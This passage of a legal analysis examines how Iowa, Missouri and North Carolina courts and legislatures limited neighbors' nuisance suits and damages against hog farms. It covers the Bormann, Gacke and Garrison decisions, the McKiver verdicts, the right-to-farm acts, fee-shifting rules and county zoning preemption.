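An easement is a right in land that somebody else owns, such as the right to drive across a neighbor's field to reach the road. It can also entitle its holder to do something on his own land that the neighbor could otherwise stop. Lavorato began from the rule that state law defines what counts as property. He then turned to an 1895 Iowa decision, against the Burlington Water Company, that had described the right to maintain a nuisance as an easement. If that is right, the county's designation had moved an interest in land from one owner to another. Before it, a farmer who filled the Bormanns' kitchen with the smell of manure could be held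 liable. Afterward the farmer could do so freely, and the privilege would pass to whoever bought the farm, just as the burden would pass to whoever bought the Bormanns' house. Easements are property under both the federal and the Iowa constitutions, and the Bormanns had not been paid for this one.

The board and the farmers answered that federal law treats a regulation as an automatic taking only if it imposes a permanent physical invasion or leaves the owner no economically beneficial use of the land. Courts judge other regulations by the balancing test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic effect on the owner, the owner's investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. Neighbors who had lost nothing so far could hardly win under that test. Lavorato thought it should make no difference whether noise and odor physically invade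 a house or merely make it miserable to live in. He relied on *Richards v. Washington Terminal Co.* (1914), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a homeowner recover for smoke that fans blew from a railway tunnel onto the house, although Congress had authorized the railroad. He called the Iowa scheme "plainly—we think flagrantly—unconstitutional".

### Gacke divides the damages

The legislature had already passed another immunity in 1995, while *Bormann* was at an early stage in the trial court. Section 657.11(2) applied throughout Iowa without any county action. Under it, no animal feeding operation could be a nuisance unless the neighbor proved either that a violation of state or federal rules had caused the harm, or that the operation had both interfered unreasonably for substantial periods and failed to use "prudent generally accepted management practices". According to Hines, the farms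 in every Iowa case so far had handled their manure by the accepted method, and the smell had escaped anyway.

Joseph and Linda Gacke had lived in Sioux County since 1974. In 1996, Pork Xtra built two hog buildings 1,300 feet from their home. The trial judge treated *Bormann* as binding, refused to apply the new immunity, and awarded the Gackes $50,000 for lost property value and $46,000 for personal harm. He denied an injunction and punitive damages.

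In *Gacke v. Pork Xtra* (2004), the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the new immunity was a taking. The statute's exception for poor management did not make up for the neighbors' loss, because a farm can cause a nuisance without being careless. But the court accepted Pork Xtra's fallback argument that it should strike down only as much of the statute as the constitution required. It reasoned that a government that takes an easement owes the owner the resulting fall in the land's market value. The takings clause therefore protected the $50,000 awarded for lost property value, but it did not stop the legislature from barring the other damages.

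Hines thinks this was a mistake. He argues that an easement for a road costs the owner little beyond some land value, whereas an easement to stink up a house also takes away the comfort of living there. He says a hog company that had to buy such a right would pay for a promise not to sue over anything. His account of the bargain is persuasive, but payments for lost value and lost comfort would overlap somewhat, because a house loses value when buyers don't want to live with the smell. The $50,000 therefore covers some of the future discomfort, but not the years the Gackes had already put up with or the extra value a family puts on its own home. Hines also points out that the state is supposed to pay when it takes property, but in *Gacke* the hog company had to pay.

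The court then found another basis for the $46,000. Article I, section 1 of the Iowa Constitution lists "acquiring, possessing and protecting property" among the inalienable rights of Iowans, and the federal Constitution has no similar clause. The judges accepted that the immunity had a legitimate purpose, promoting animal agriculture, which benefits the public, but they asked whether it was "unduly oppressive" to the people it burdened. They found that it was for the Gackes, because the law gave the producer the right to use his land "without due regard for the personal and property rights of his neighbor". Iowa State University Extension's *Prestage Farms CAFO in Poweshiek County not protected from nuisance suit* reprints this passage.

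Three facts had persuaded the court, and later judges turned them into a test. Neighbors could get past the immunity if they

- received no particular benefit from it beyond what the general public received,
- suffered significant hardship, and
- had lived on their property long before any animal operation began next door, and had spent considerable sums improving it.

The last requirement made it matter again who was there first. The Lannons, whose Indiana house was built forty-two years before the hogs came, would have had a good case in Iowa.

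### The 2017 damage limits

Under this test, the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld an award in *McIlrath v. Prestage Farms* (2016) of $100,000 for a woman's past loss of enjoyment of her farm and $300,000 for future loss. She also received $62,500 for lost land value, an amount the trial court had reduced because she owned the land jointly with her husband, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Court of Appeals Affirms Half-Million Dollar Nuisance Verdict*.

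The legislature enacted section 657.11A the next year, probably in response to *McIlrath*. Hines found no proof of the connection in the legislative history, but he finds it hard to believe that farm organizations had missed the case. The new section declares a nuisance from an animal feeding operation permanent, so the neighbor is compensated once for all future harm. It sets requirements for proving lost property value and harm to health. It also caps damages for annoyance and lost enjoyment in proportion to the sum of the other two awards. Hines gives the cap as half the sum, though the code appears to allow one and a half times. Assuming no award for health, the cap would have reduced the *McIlrath* plaintiff's $400,000 to $93,750 at the higher figure or $31,250 at the lower.

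These limits don't apply if the farm broke the rules or failed to use prudent practices, which are nearly the same circumstances in which the immunity doesn't apply. So they matter almost entirely to neighbors who have overcome the immunity on constitutional grounds. This supports Hines's reading that the legislators had accepted that the court would let some neighbors sue and were trying to hold down the cost. But they left the old immunity in the code, where a court with a different view of the constitution could still enforce it.

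### From Honomichl to Garrison

In *Honomichl v. Valley View Swine* (2018), both sides asked the Iowa Supreme Court to abandon the *Gacke* test, according to Laird (2018). The neighbors wanted the immunity struck down for everyone, and the hog companies wanted it upheld. The case began when 69 people sued over two Wapello County operations that raised hogs under contract with JBS Live Pork. The trial judge ruled that the immunity was unconstitutional as applied to eight of them. The Supreme Court sent the case back because she had not held a hearing on the facts that the *Gacke* test requires.

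The court kept the test, finding it "still compatible with present conditions" while acknowledging that Iowa had since increased the minimum distance between hog buildings and houses, required manure management plans, and adopted a scoring system for new sites. Justices Waterman and Mansfield agreed only with the result and wrote separately that *Gacke* should be overruled, so Hines overstates the agreement in calling the decision a unanimous reaffirmation.

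Four years later they had two more votes. Gordon Garrison, an agricultural engineer by training, bought about 300 acres in Emmet County in 1972 and raised sheep there until 2018. In December 2015 New Fashion Pork opened a building for up to 8,800 hogs, uphill and about half a mile from his property line. Garrison recorded the smell on a calendar. It reached him on more than 100 days a year, sometimes all day. The company moved its fans and installed an electrostatic fence, the first on any hog farm, on the side facing him. In 2018 it spread manure on frozen ground, which state rules forbid, and paid a $4,800 penalty.

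Garrison sued in federal court over water pollution and lost because he lacked expert evidence, then sued in state court in 2020. The trial judge held that he failed the *Gacke* test because he had raised livestock himself and so had received some benefit from the immunity, although nobody had ever sued him. The judge had not ruled on Garrison's claim for a taking of his land's value, so his lawyers filed a motion asking him to. Five days later the judge dismissed the case without mentioning the motion, and Garrison appealed before getting a ruling on it. Under Iowa procedure, appealing at that point abandoned the claim, which was the one precedent most clearly favored, provided he could prove a nuisance.

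Only the inalienable rights clause was left, and the court overruled that half of *Gacke* by 4 to 3. Waterman, writing for the majority, argued that the earlier court had made up the three-part test "out of whole cloth", citing no authority, and that no other state had adopted it. Before and after *Gacke*, the court had judged claims under the clause by rational basis review, as when it upheld a law on payday loans and an immunity for insurers' workplace safety inspections.

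He also thought the test unworkable because judges could not tell what counted as a benefit. It was unclear, for example, whether Garrison benefited because nobody sued over his sheep or because tenants spread manure on his fields in two other counties. He also objected that the hearing on hardship and on who came first would cover much the same evidence as the trial. The complaint about duplicate hearings is fair, but the vagueness of "benefit" is a weaker reason to overrule a precedent, since the court could have defined the word.

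The majority applied rational basis review and accepted the legislature's stated reasons for the immunity, which were to spare farmers the cost of defending nuisance suits and to encourage people to enter farming. It said elected legislators should weigh the interests of hog producers against those of their neighbors. Garrison could still have won by proving that New Fashion Pork had departed from accepted practices, but he had no witness to say what those practices were. He also did not argue on appeal that the frozen-ground violation had caused his losses, and the court upheld the dismissal.

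### The concurrence and the dissents

Mansfield, joined by Waterman, made the best argument for the majority's side in a concurrence. He said that government may never take property without paying, but that legislatures change common law rules all the time. If the constitution had frozen the common law of 1857, a deserted husband could still sue his wife's lover and trade unions would be illegal. In his view, *Gacke* had created a claim that was not property but that the legislature still could not freely alter. He admitted that he might choose the three-part test if he were the philosopher king of Iowa, but he thought it had no limit as constitutional law, because everyone can name some law that burdens them without particularly benefiting them.

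Justice Appel argued in dissent that the test had precedents. Courts had been asking whether regulations were "unduly oppressive" since an 1894 U.S. Supreme Court case about illegal fishing nets, and Texas judges had used similar reasoning in 2015 to strike down licensing rules for eyebrow threaders. He thought the drafters of the 1857 constitution had put the inalienable rights clause first because they expected special interests to capture legislatures. The majority's objection that the three factors appear nowhere in the constitution's text applies equally to rational basis review. Appel asked whether the state could tell long-standing residents to "take one for the team" for the private profit of the owners next door.

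Justice McDonald would have dropped the three-part test. He argued that the police power exists to stop people from using their property to injure others, so the state cannot use it to license such injuries. He traced that principle from *Aldred's Case* to an 1872 Iowa ruling against a hog pen. He therefore considered the immunity invalid against every neighbor, including one who kept livestock. Mansfield replied that McDonald had described the statute inaccurately, since neighbors could still sue over farms that broke the rules or ignored accepted practices. McDonald's principle would also reach well beyond farms. The majority warned in a footnote that the dissenters' reading of the clause would jeopardize wind energy in Iowa.

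Justice Oxley joined both dissents. Hines agrees with them and blames the result on an almost complete change in the court's membership. His better legal point is that the court in *Gacke* had relied on two earlier Iowa cases, from 1915 and 1995, for the "unduly oppressive" standard. But the challenger had won only the 1915 case, about licenses for traveling merchants, so the standard in *Gacke* was in fact much stricter on the legislature than what Iowa judges had normally applied.

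### What a family like the Gackes would keep

The trial judge in *Gacke* put the loss in land value at $50,000 and the personal harm at $46,000. These sums illustrate how much money is at stake in each ruling when a family proves a nuisance against a neighboring hog farm that obeys every rule and follows accepted practices.

| Rule | Land value | Personal harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law, with no immunity | $50,000 | $46,000 | $96,000 |
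| Immunity with no constitutional limit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *Weinhold*: the farm caused the harm before it had immunity | $50,000 | $46,000 | $96,000 |
| *Bormann*: the whole immunity is void | $50,000 | $46,000 | $96,000 |
| *Gacke* and *Honomichl*, if the family passes the three-part test | $50,000 | $46,000 | $96,000 |
| *Gacke* and *Honomichl*, if the family fails it | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
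| *Garrison*, if the family makes a takings claim in time | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| *Garrison*, if it makes the claim too late | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The 2017 ceiling would apply only if the family recovers for personal harm. If the ceiling were one and a half times the land award, it would be $75,000, and the family would keep all $96,000. If it were half the land award, it would reduce the $46,000 for personal harm to $25,000.

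So *Garrison* costs this family $46,000. If their lawyer works for a third of the award, the fee falls from $32,000 to about $16,700. Odor cases need appraisers and often experts on farm practice, as Garrison's did, and $16,700 would pay for little of that work. A family in a cheap house loses a larger share of its award. With the figures from *McIlrath*, the recovery would drop from $462,500 to $62,500. Iowa law also makes neighbors pay the farm's costs if a court finds their suit frivolous, and the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld such an order in 2020.

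### Why the argument fails elsewhere

In *Moon v. North Idaho Farmers Association* (2004), a state law gave immunity to grass farmers whose stubble burning sent smoke onto other people's land. Idaho's Supreme Court declined to hold that this immunity created an easement. An Indiana appeals court found nothing in *Lindsey v. DeGroot* (2009) to suggest that Indiana shared Iowa's "seemingly unique" view. In *Himsel* (2019), the same court found no taking and no violation of the state constitution's guarantees of open courts and equal privileges. Texas judges rejected a takings claim against a cattle feedlot, and courts in Missouri and North Carolina upheld limits on suits against hog farms. In a 2022 wind farm case, South Dakota's Supreme Court wrote, "We have never regarded the right to maintain a nuisance as an easement."

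The first difficulty for neighbors is that *Bormann* depends on Iowa's 1895 precedent. A court without such a precedent can treat the right to sue over a smell as an ordinary common law rule, in which nobody has a vested right. Neighbors may still lose even if a court calls the immunity an easement. Richardson and Feitshans compare *Bormann* with a Washington case, *Buchanan v. Simplot Feeders*, in which the court described that state's law as giving farms a kind of easement against urban development that arrives later, whereas the Bormanns already owned their land.

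If the easement theory fails, the neighbors must rely on the ordinary takings tests, which are a poor fit for their claims. Smell is not a permanent physical occupation, as a cable box bolted to a roof is. A hog barn usually doesn't destroy a house's entire value either, even when the loss is as heavy as the Himsels and Lannons claimed. That leaves *Penn Central* balancing, in which promoting agriculture counts in the state's favor.

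The neighbors' best authority is still *Richards*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a legislature may legalize a public nuisance but "may not confer immunity from action for a private nuisance". The holding was narrower than that language, which read literally would invalidate every right-to-farm law. The homeowner won because fans in a railroad tunnel concentrated the smoke on his house, and the Court did not make railroads compensate everyone along the line for ordinary noise and soot. Neighbors of a hog barn can argue that their situation is like his. Defenders of the immunity can argue that farm odor is a general burden of living in farm country, an argument that is much stronger for a field that gets manure twice a year than for a new building with 8,000 hogs.

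Mansfield's distinction between property and common law rules is also less clear than it sounds. Abolishing suits against a wife's lover doesn't lower anyone's land value, but abolishing suits against hog barns can leave the house next door worth $50,000 less and spare the barn's owner from paying for the loss. Hines adds that most lawyers would readily call the right a polluter buys by paying permanent damages, as in *Boomer*, an easement. It is odd for the same right to stop being property when the polluter gets it for free. Courts in other states reply that Iowa is alone in treating the right as property, but that doesn't really answer the objection.

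McDonald also attributed Iowa's isolation to its harsher statute. Most states give neighbors a year or two to sue before the immunity begins, while Iowa's immunity began at once. The majority answered that courts in Idaho, Missouri, New York and South Dakota had upheld immunities with no such period. Those cases give the majority limited support, because South Dakota's concerned wind turbines, Idaho's concerned burning stubble, Missouri's law still compensates neighbors for lost land value, and the New York challenge rested on due process. But McDonald's contrast is also weak, because a waiting period can fail to help neighbors, as it did in *Himsel*.

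### What Garrison left undecided

*Garrison* left *Bormann* and the takings half of *Gacke* in place. The majority wrote that neighbors could still seek compensation for the fall in their property's value as a taking, and in April 2026 Hines still described this as the law in Iowa. He doubts it will last. He expects the hog industry to ask the court to overrule both cases, and thinks at least two justices would welcome the chance, but he isn't sure about the other two votes they would need. Kissell (2024), in *Extending Protections for CAFOs Is the Wrong Move for Iowa Courts*, also warns that *Bormann* could be overruled next.

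The majority's repeated description of Iowa as an outlier points that way. But Mansfield defended the result in *Garrison* partly by arguing that neighbors could still recover the lost value of their land. He treated that loss as constitutionally protected property, and he and Waterman would have to explain why it no longer was.

The effect of the 2017 act is also an open question. Hines is baffled that a majority so deferential to the legislature ignored its most recent law on farm nuisances. He wanted the court to read that law, section 657.11A, as a compromise that lets neighbors recover limited damages. But the court did not need to reach the issue, because once it had upheld the immunity there were no damages left to limit. Hines's reading would also require the 2017 act to have replaced the older immunity, which legislators never repealed. So if the court overrules *Bormann*, a family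 in the Gackes' position would recover nothing from a hog farm that follows the rules.

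## Damage verdicts against hog producers and the laws that followed, 2010–2021

In 2011, Missouri's legislature limited what neighbors could win in lawsuits against hog farms, and North Carolina and Iowa did the same in 2017. Neighbors in Missouri and North Carolina were suing hog companies in large numbers over years of bad smells, and juries sometimes awarded them far more than their houses were worth.

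### Premium Standard and the $11 million verdict

By 2010 hog companies had been losing odor cases in northern Missouri for about a decade. In *Vernon Hanes et al. v. Continental Grain Company et al* (2001), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld awards of $100,000 each to people living near four hog farms. In 2006 a jury awarded six plaintiffs $4.5 million against Premium Standard Farms, one of the region's biggest producers, according to JD Journal (2010).

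The largest award came in March 2010. Fifteen people from seven households near a Premium Standard operation in Gentry County had sued over the smell they had lived with since 1999. The smell came partly from a "traveling gun" that sprayed liquid manure about 300 feet into the air. After a four-week trial, the jury gave thirteen of them $825,000 each, one $250,000 and one $75,000, for a total of $11.05 million. Seeger Weiss, one of the neighbors' law firms, calls it the largest known verdict of its kind in the country in *$11 Million Verdict* (2011).

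The neighbors won this much without claiming that their land had lost value. They could do so because Missouri treated the smell as a temporary nuisance, meaning one the polluter could stop, however long it had lasted. The owner of the affected land could recover lost rental value, plus compensation for discomfort and lost quality of life, and no formula set the amount for these last two. The $825,000 per person comes to about $75,000 a year over the eleven years.

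Premium Standard argued on appeal that no award should greatly exceed the value of the property. In *John Owens, et al. vs. Contigroup Companies, Inc., et al* (2011), the Missouri Court of Appeals found no authority for such a limit and upheld the whole award. The court also noted that the neighbors' lawyers had asked the jury for $2.8 million per household and that the company had never suggested a fair figure. The company had argued only that the smell was not bad enough to count, and that choice probably contributed to the size of the verdict.

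Other Missouri juries awarded less. In 2011 one awarded about a dozen people $2 million over an Iowa-based company's hogs, and a few weeks later another sided 9 to 3 with Premium Standard against a farmer who wanted $3 million, as National Hog Farmer's *Court Favors Premium Standard Farms in Missouri Odor Lawsuit* (2011) reported. The region was divided. *Odor Problem Pits Hog Farm Operator Against State, Divides Towns* (Dillon and Campbell, 2010) described about 1,500 people packing a school gymnasium one snowy night in February 2010 to support the company. After the $11 million verdict, Premium Standard warned that it would seriously consider not investing further in Missouri, according to Brownfield Ag News' *11 Million dollar verdict against hog operation*.

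### Missouri's 2011 limits

The Missouri legislature responded with a law that took effect on August 28, 2011, five months after the appeals court upheld the verdict. *Section 537.296* (2022) of the Missouri Revised Statutes covers nuisances from land used mainly for crops or animals. A neighbor can recover only the loss in the property's rental value for a temporary nuisance, or in its market value for a permanent one, plus medical costs if objective, documented evidence shows that the nuisance caused the condition. Neighbors cannot recover for discomfort or lost enjoyment unless they have another claim that does not depend on the nuisance.

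Several smaller provisions also favor the farm. If a neighbor wins once and sues again over similar activity, the nuisance counts as permanent, so the farm pays for the property's lost market value and the neighbor cannot keep suing. Someone who lives in a house without owning or leasing it cannot sue. Either side can make the jury visit the property when more than $1 million is at stake. The court files the judgment with the county recorder of deeds to alert future buyers of the neighbor's property to the nuisance.

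Suppose a couple's house would rent for $1,000 a month, and the smell cuts that by 40%. Over eleven years they lose $52,800 in rental value. Two Gentry County neighbors with full awards received $1.65 million between them for the same period. A lawyer paid a third of the award would earn $17,600 under the statute and $550,000 without it. The $17,600 would not cover a four-week trial with expert witnesses, although many households suing together could share the cost.

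### Labrayere v. Bohr Farms

Days after the law took effect, Bohr Farms opened a building for more than 4,000 hogs owned by Cargill. Neighbors sued both companies but admitted that they were not claiming lost rental value or documented medical conditions, so their suit depended on overturning the statute.

The Missouri Supreme Court's *Labrayere v. Bohr Farms, LLC* (2015) rejected every constitutional argument against the statute. The neighbors said that the state had taken their right to enjoy their homes and given it to a private business. Judge Teitelman, writing for the majority, answered that the statute does not authorize nuisances, since the farm still has to pay for the harm it does, and that helping the agricultural economy is a public purpose. He added that even if there had been a taking, the statute provides lost rental value, the usual compensation for a temporary one. The neighbors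 also asked for strict scrutiny, arguing that rural people lack the political power to keep such farms away. The court applied rational basis review instead, noting that the law benefits many rural landowners.

In *Gacke*, Iowa's court had read the takings clause in much the same way, as protecting the value of the land but not the comfort of living on it, but it let the Gackes recover for discomfort under the inalienable rights clause. The Missouri neighbors also invoked their constitution's clause on the right to enjoy the gains of one's own industry, and lost. Teitelman accepted that a statute could conceivably cut nuisance damages so far that it amounted to a taking. He declined to decide whether the rule on repeat suits gives the farm an easement, because none of these neighbors had sued before.

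Judge Fischer and two colleagues thought there was no taking at all, because neighbors could still ask for an injunction. But judges balancing hardships rarely close a large farm. Under the 2011 law, if a farmer makes a good-faith effort to fix a nuisance, it is treated as unfixable and therefore permanent, which limits the neighbor to a single payment for lost market value. After the ruling, all of Missouri's remaining nuisance cases of this kind were over, according to Faegre Drinker, a law firm that reported the result as a win for Cargill.

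### Five hundred neighbors and one company

North Carolina's dispute involved more people and one dominant company. Murphy-Brown, a subsidiary of Smithfield Foods, owned the hogs, and local growers raised them under contract. The farms flushed manure into open lagoons and sprayed it onto fields. In 1997 the legislature banned new farms of this type but let existing ones continue. Smithfield agreed in 2000 to pay for research into alternatives and to adopt any that proved feasible. In 2006 the expert in charge found that existing farms could not afford any of the alternatives, based on an analysis that left out Smithfield's profits.

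Neighbors began suing in state court in 2013, naming both the company and its growers. The next year they dropped those cases and sued Murphy-Brown alone in federal court, because they had learned how completely it controlled the farms. About 500 people took part in 26 suits.

The first case to reach trial concerned Kinlaw Farms in Bladen County. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *McKiver v. Murphy-Brown, LLC* (2020), the farm held nearly 15,000 hogs, which produced about 153,000 pounds of waste a day, and it sprayed some eight million gallons of it a year. In summer the farm could spray three to five days a week, for six hours at a time. Dead hogs rotted in open dumpsters and drew buzzards and flies. Murphy-Brown set the truck schedule, and on one night in 2016 at least twelve trucks passed the neighbors' homes between midnight and six.

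Murphy-Brown's main defense was the right-to-farm law, whose 1979 wording about "changed conditions" in the locality protects a farm from people who arrive later. Judge Earl Britt ruled in November 2017 that the law did not apply because the plaintiffs or their relatives had lived there before the hogs came, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge cuts $50M punitive damages award to neighbors of smelly hog farm*. Britt gave the words their ordinary meaning, whereas Indiana's judges, applying a statute with nearly the same phrase, counted a 1926 farmhouse as a changed condition once its owners had retired. The defense also failed in the other early trials, the law firm Perkins Coie noted.

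### The first verdict, step by step

In April 2018 the jury awarded each of the ten plaintiffs $75,000 in compensatory damages and $5 million in punitive damages, for totals of $750,000 and $50 million. (The appeals court's opinion gives the punitive total as $5 million, the amount for one plaintiff.) North Carolina caps punitive damages for each plaintiff at $250,000 or three times the compensatory award, whichever is greater. Three times $75,000 is $225,000, so the $250,000 limit applied. The cap reduced total punitive damages to $2.5 million and the whole award from $50.75 million to $3.25 million.

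That cap was already law when the neighbors sued, but because it rose with compensatory damages, a jury that awarded more compensation also raised the limit on punitive damages. In August 2018 a third jury awarded six neighbors of another farm $473.5 million, including $23.5 million in compensation. The cap limited punitive damages to three times the compensation, so the judge could reduce the total only to $94 million. But in December 2018 another jury awarded eight neighbors only $102,400 in total, including $100 each to four of them.

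### The 2017 and 2018 acts

The legislature closed that gap in May 2017, before any of these juries had met, by overriding Governor Roy Cooper's veto of a bill that limits compensation in farm nuisance cases to lost market value, or to lost rental value if the nuisance is temporary. An early draft would have covered the pending suits. Legislators worried that this was unfair and possibly unconstitutional, and the final version applied only to suits filed afterward.

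The 2018 Farm Act went further. Cooper vetoed it too, and the legislature overrode him in June, two months after the first verdict. A neighbor can now sue only if

- the neighbor legally possesses the affected property,
- the property lies within half a mile of the source of the alleged nuisance, and
- the suit begins within a year of the farm's opening or of a "fundamental change" in it.

Under the list the legislature adopted in 2013, a farm that expands or switches products has not made such a change. The deadline to sue a hog farm that opened in the 1990s passed in the 1990s, even if the neighbors were there first. The act also rules out punitive damages unless the farm has had a criminal conviction or a regulator's enforcement action over the same conduct within the previous three years.

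The two acts would have left the McKiver plaintiffs with nothing, because they had agreed not to claim lost property or rental value.

| Rule | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total for ten plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdict | $750,000 | $50 million | $50.75 million |
| After the older punitive cap | $750,000 | $2.5 million | $3.25 million |
| Under the 2017 act | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Under the 2018 act | no suit allowed | no suit allowed | $0 |

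With evidence of lost rental value, the 2017 act would have allowed them something, but the 2018 act would still have barred the suit.

Paul Lewis, whose family had lived for two generations on a 106-acre farm in White Oak, North Carolina, sued Murphy-Brown in 2020 over a 14,700-hog operation about 600 yards from his home. He lost, largely because of the right-to-farm law, according to Barn Raiser's *How “Right-to-Farm” Laws Betray Farmers, Disenfranchise Voters and Empower Corporations*, an excerpt from a book by Diamond, Ashwood and three colleagues. Lewis seems to have had much the same complaint as the ten plaintiffs in McKiver, who had sued six years earlier.

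### The appeal and the settlement

In November 2020, the appeals court rejected Murphy-Brown's argument that the 2017 act only clarified existing law and therefore covered the McKiver case. The act's title began "An Act to Clarify the Remedies," but the court held that the act changed the law. North Carolina courts had let neighbors recover for annoyance and discomfort for more than a century, and the earlier right-to-farm law had not mentioned damages.

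The company also argued that it could not owe punitive damages because the farm had all its permits and none of the plaintiffs had complained to the company directly. The judges answered that a lawful business can be a nuisance, and that the jury had good evidence that Murphy-Brown knew the effects of its methods. The company had collected hundreds of newspaper articles about neighbors' complaints. It had also told growers not to spray when they knew neighbors were planning a wedding or a cookout, which strongly suggests that it expected the spray to bother people.

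Murphy-Brown did win a new trial, but only on the amount of punitive damages. The jury had heard what its parent companies were worth and what they paid their executives, including $245 million to four people over four years. The judges thought this was relevant to whether Murphy-Brown could afford to fix the problem, but not to how much it should pay as punishment. Judge Wilkinson agreed, but wrote separately that the verdict, "once capped, was essentially a just one." He described the plaintiffs as mostly minorities of modest means, and the conditions at Kinlaw as outrageous.

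That new trial never took place. Shortly after the ruling, Smithfield announced a settlement of all the pending cases, according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *Appellate Court Affirms Liability in North Carolina Nuisance Case; Smithfield Announces Settlement* (2020). The company did not disclose the terms.

Three community and environmental groups had meanwhile asked the state courts to strike down the 2017 and 2018 acts. A panel of three trial judges dismissed their case in December 2020, and a year later the North Carolina Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the dismissal in *Rural Empowerment Ass'n for Cmty. Help v. State of N.C* (2021). The groups had argued that the acts violated property rights and the right to a jury trial, and gave one industry special favors. The judges considered protecting agriculture a legitimate use of the police power. Goeringer (2022), in *North Carolina Court Rejects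 Challenges to Changes Made to State Right-to-Farm Law*, points out that the court ruled on the acts as written. A neighbor could still argue that they are unconstitutional in his own case, though the court's reasoning gives that argument little support. The state Supreme Court turned down a further appeal in December 2022 (Jensen, *North Carolina Supreme Court Denies Appeal Challenging Right to Farm Act*).

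### Did the verdicts endanger growers?

Farm groups told the appeals court that suits like these were "a dire threat to hog farming" in a state where the industry supports 46,000 jobs. Their best evidence was Kinlaw Farms, where Murphy-Brown removed its hogs within weeks of the verdict and left the grower with empty buildings. A grower with a seven-figure loan and one customer could reasonably fear the same. After another verdict that summer, more than a thousand people rallied for the growers in Duplin County.

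But Murphy-Brown made that decision itself. It told Kinlaw that he had broken its operating procedures, although at trial it had insisted that he followed them exactly. The judges pointed out that the verdict did not require the company to leave. It could have kept its hogs there and covered the lagoons, and its president had testified that the money for covers would come from Smithfield or its parent. The neighbors had also stopped suing the growers in 2014, so no grower owed any of the damages. The 2017 and 2018 acts protect Murphy-Brown and its growers equally, although a legislature worried mainly about growers could have made the hogs' owner liable for nuisance or required it to compensate growers it dropped because of a suit.

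The industry had a better complaint about how juries measured the harm. Illinois Public Media's *Lawsuits Over Animal Manure Wafting Toward Meat Companies, Away From Farmers* reported that Zippy Duvall, the president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, said jurors should visit the farm and hear odor measurements. Murphy-Brown had an expert who measured the odor at Kinlaw and found it below nuisance levels. Judge Britt excluded her study because North Carolina has no numerical standard for odor, but he let her testify that people's own reports of smells are unreliable. With no standard and no formula for discomfort, one jury can give a neighbor $100 and another several million, which makes it hard for a company to insure or plan. An odor standard, or a cap like Iowa's that ties the award for discomfort to the neighbor's other losses, would have made verdicts easier to predict and been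 a much smaller step than setting the value of discomfort at zero.

### Making the loser pay

Damage limits reduce the amount a neighbor can win. Fee-shifting clauses make the losing side pay the other's legal bill, so a neighbor also risks more by suing. American courts normally leave each side to pay its own.

Wisconsin's fee-shifting clause is among the toughest. If a neighbor claims that a farming practice is a nuisance and the court disagrees, the judge must order the neighbor to pay the farmer's litigation expenses, including reasonable fees for lawyers, expert witnesses and engineers, even if the neighbor sued in good faith or the case was close. The clause does not require a farmer who loses to pay the neighbor's expenses. The state's Court of Appeals interpreted it in *Zink v. Khwaja* (2000). Texas also makes neighbors pay the farmer's costs if they sue a farm that has already operated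 for a year. Iowa and North Carolina shift fees only when a suit is frivolous or, in North Carolina, malicious.

The difference matters most in cases that neighbors might well win. Suppose ten neighbors would each receive $75,000 if they won, the amount of compensatory damages in McKiver, and the company's defense costs $1 million. Under a rule like Wisconsin's, each risks having to pay $100,000. If their lawyer takes a third of any award, each stands to gain $50,000, so suing makes sense only if their chance of winning is better than two in three. Under a frivolous-suit rule, they could reasonably sue with a much weaker case. If a statute like Missouri's cut the award to $10,000 each, they would need about a 94% chance of winning under the Wisconsin rule.

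### Did the laws follow the verdicts?

Missouri's legislature rewrote its agricultural nuisance statute in 2011, after a big verdict, but it had first enacted that section in 2009 and amended it in 2010. By 2011, neighbors had been winning suits for years. McEowen's *Missouri Supreme Court Upholds Ag Nuisance Statute* describes the law as a response to suits against agriculture. North Carolina's legislature passed the 2017 act eleven months before the first verdict there and the 2018 act after it. In both states, legislators seem to have reacted to the threat of mass litigation as much as to any particular award.

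New Mexico fits that pattern. Its legislature amended its right-to-farm law in 2016 after residents in the south of the state had sued a group of dairies, and the suits themselves seem to have prompted the change. Iowa comes closest to a case of a verdict producing a law, since the appeals court upheld the *McIlrath* award in 2016 and the legislature limited damages the next year. Indiana and Oklahoma, by contrast, rewrote their laws in 2005 and 2009 without any comparable award against a farm.

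Verdicts may have had more influence on the kind of protection that legislatures chose. Indiana and Oklahoma made it harder to sue. Missouri and Iowa, where neighbors had already overcome the immunity or judges had refused to enforce it, instead limited the damages neighbors could recover. North Carolina did both within fourteen months.

Verdicts in one state can also worry legislators in another, and a company that operates in many states has reason to seek the same protection in all of them. In 2019 Keira Lombardo, a Smithfield vice president, told a reporter that the North Carolina verdicts had "scared family farmers and lawmakers" in farm states and called new legislation "a commonsense reaction."

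## How counties lost power over animal operations, 1995–2023

Neighbors who object to a planned hog barn can ask the county to refuse the site, require more distance from houses, or make the owner monitor the groundwater. Several Midwestern counties wrote rules like these in the 1990s as large confinements spread, but legislatures and courts in Illinois, Iowa and Missouri blocked them.

A county has only the powers its state leaves it, so a legislature could end local rules simply by making its intention clear, without showing that the rules were unreasonable. Most of the lawsuits were about whether the legislature had made its intention clear.

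### Zoning exemptions for agriculture

Several states let counties zone rural land but exempted farms. Tennessee counties cannot zone buildings used mainly for agriculture. Missouri's zoning law for smaller counties, Missouri Revised Statutes' *Section 64.620* (2023), dates from 1951 and exempts livestock, as well as farm buildings outside flood hazard areas. Courts then had to decide whether a building holding thousands of hogs was a farm building. The Iowa Supreme Court (1996) held in a Cass County case that it was, so Iowa counties could not zone hog confinements.

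The same dispute reached the Illinois Supreme Court from Knox County, where a company called The Highlands planned a large hog facility in the late 1990s. The county issued construction permits, but neighbors appealed, which put the permits on hold. According to the 1998 appellate opinion on the Caselaw Access Project, the neighbors were worried about the waste and its odor. The company asked the courts to stop the county from applying its zoning rules. Diamond and colleagues quote the county's reply that the facility was closer to an industry than to a farm and that the state needed "a 21st-century clarification of what agriculture is".

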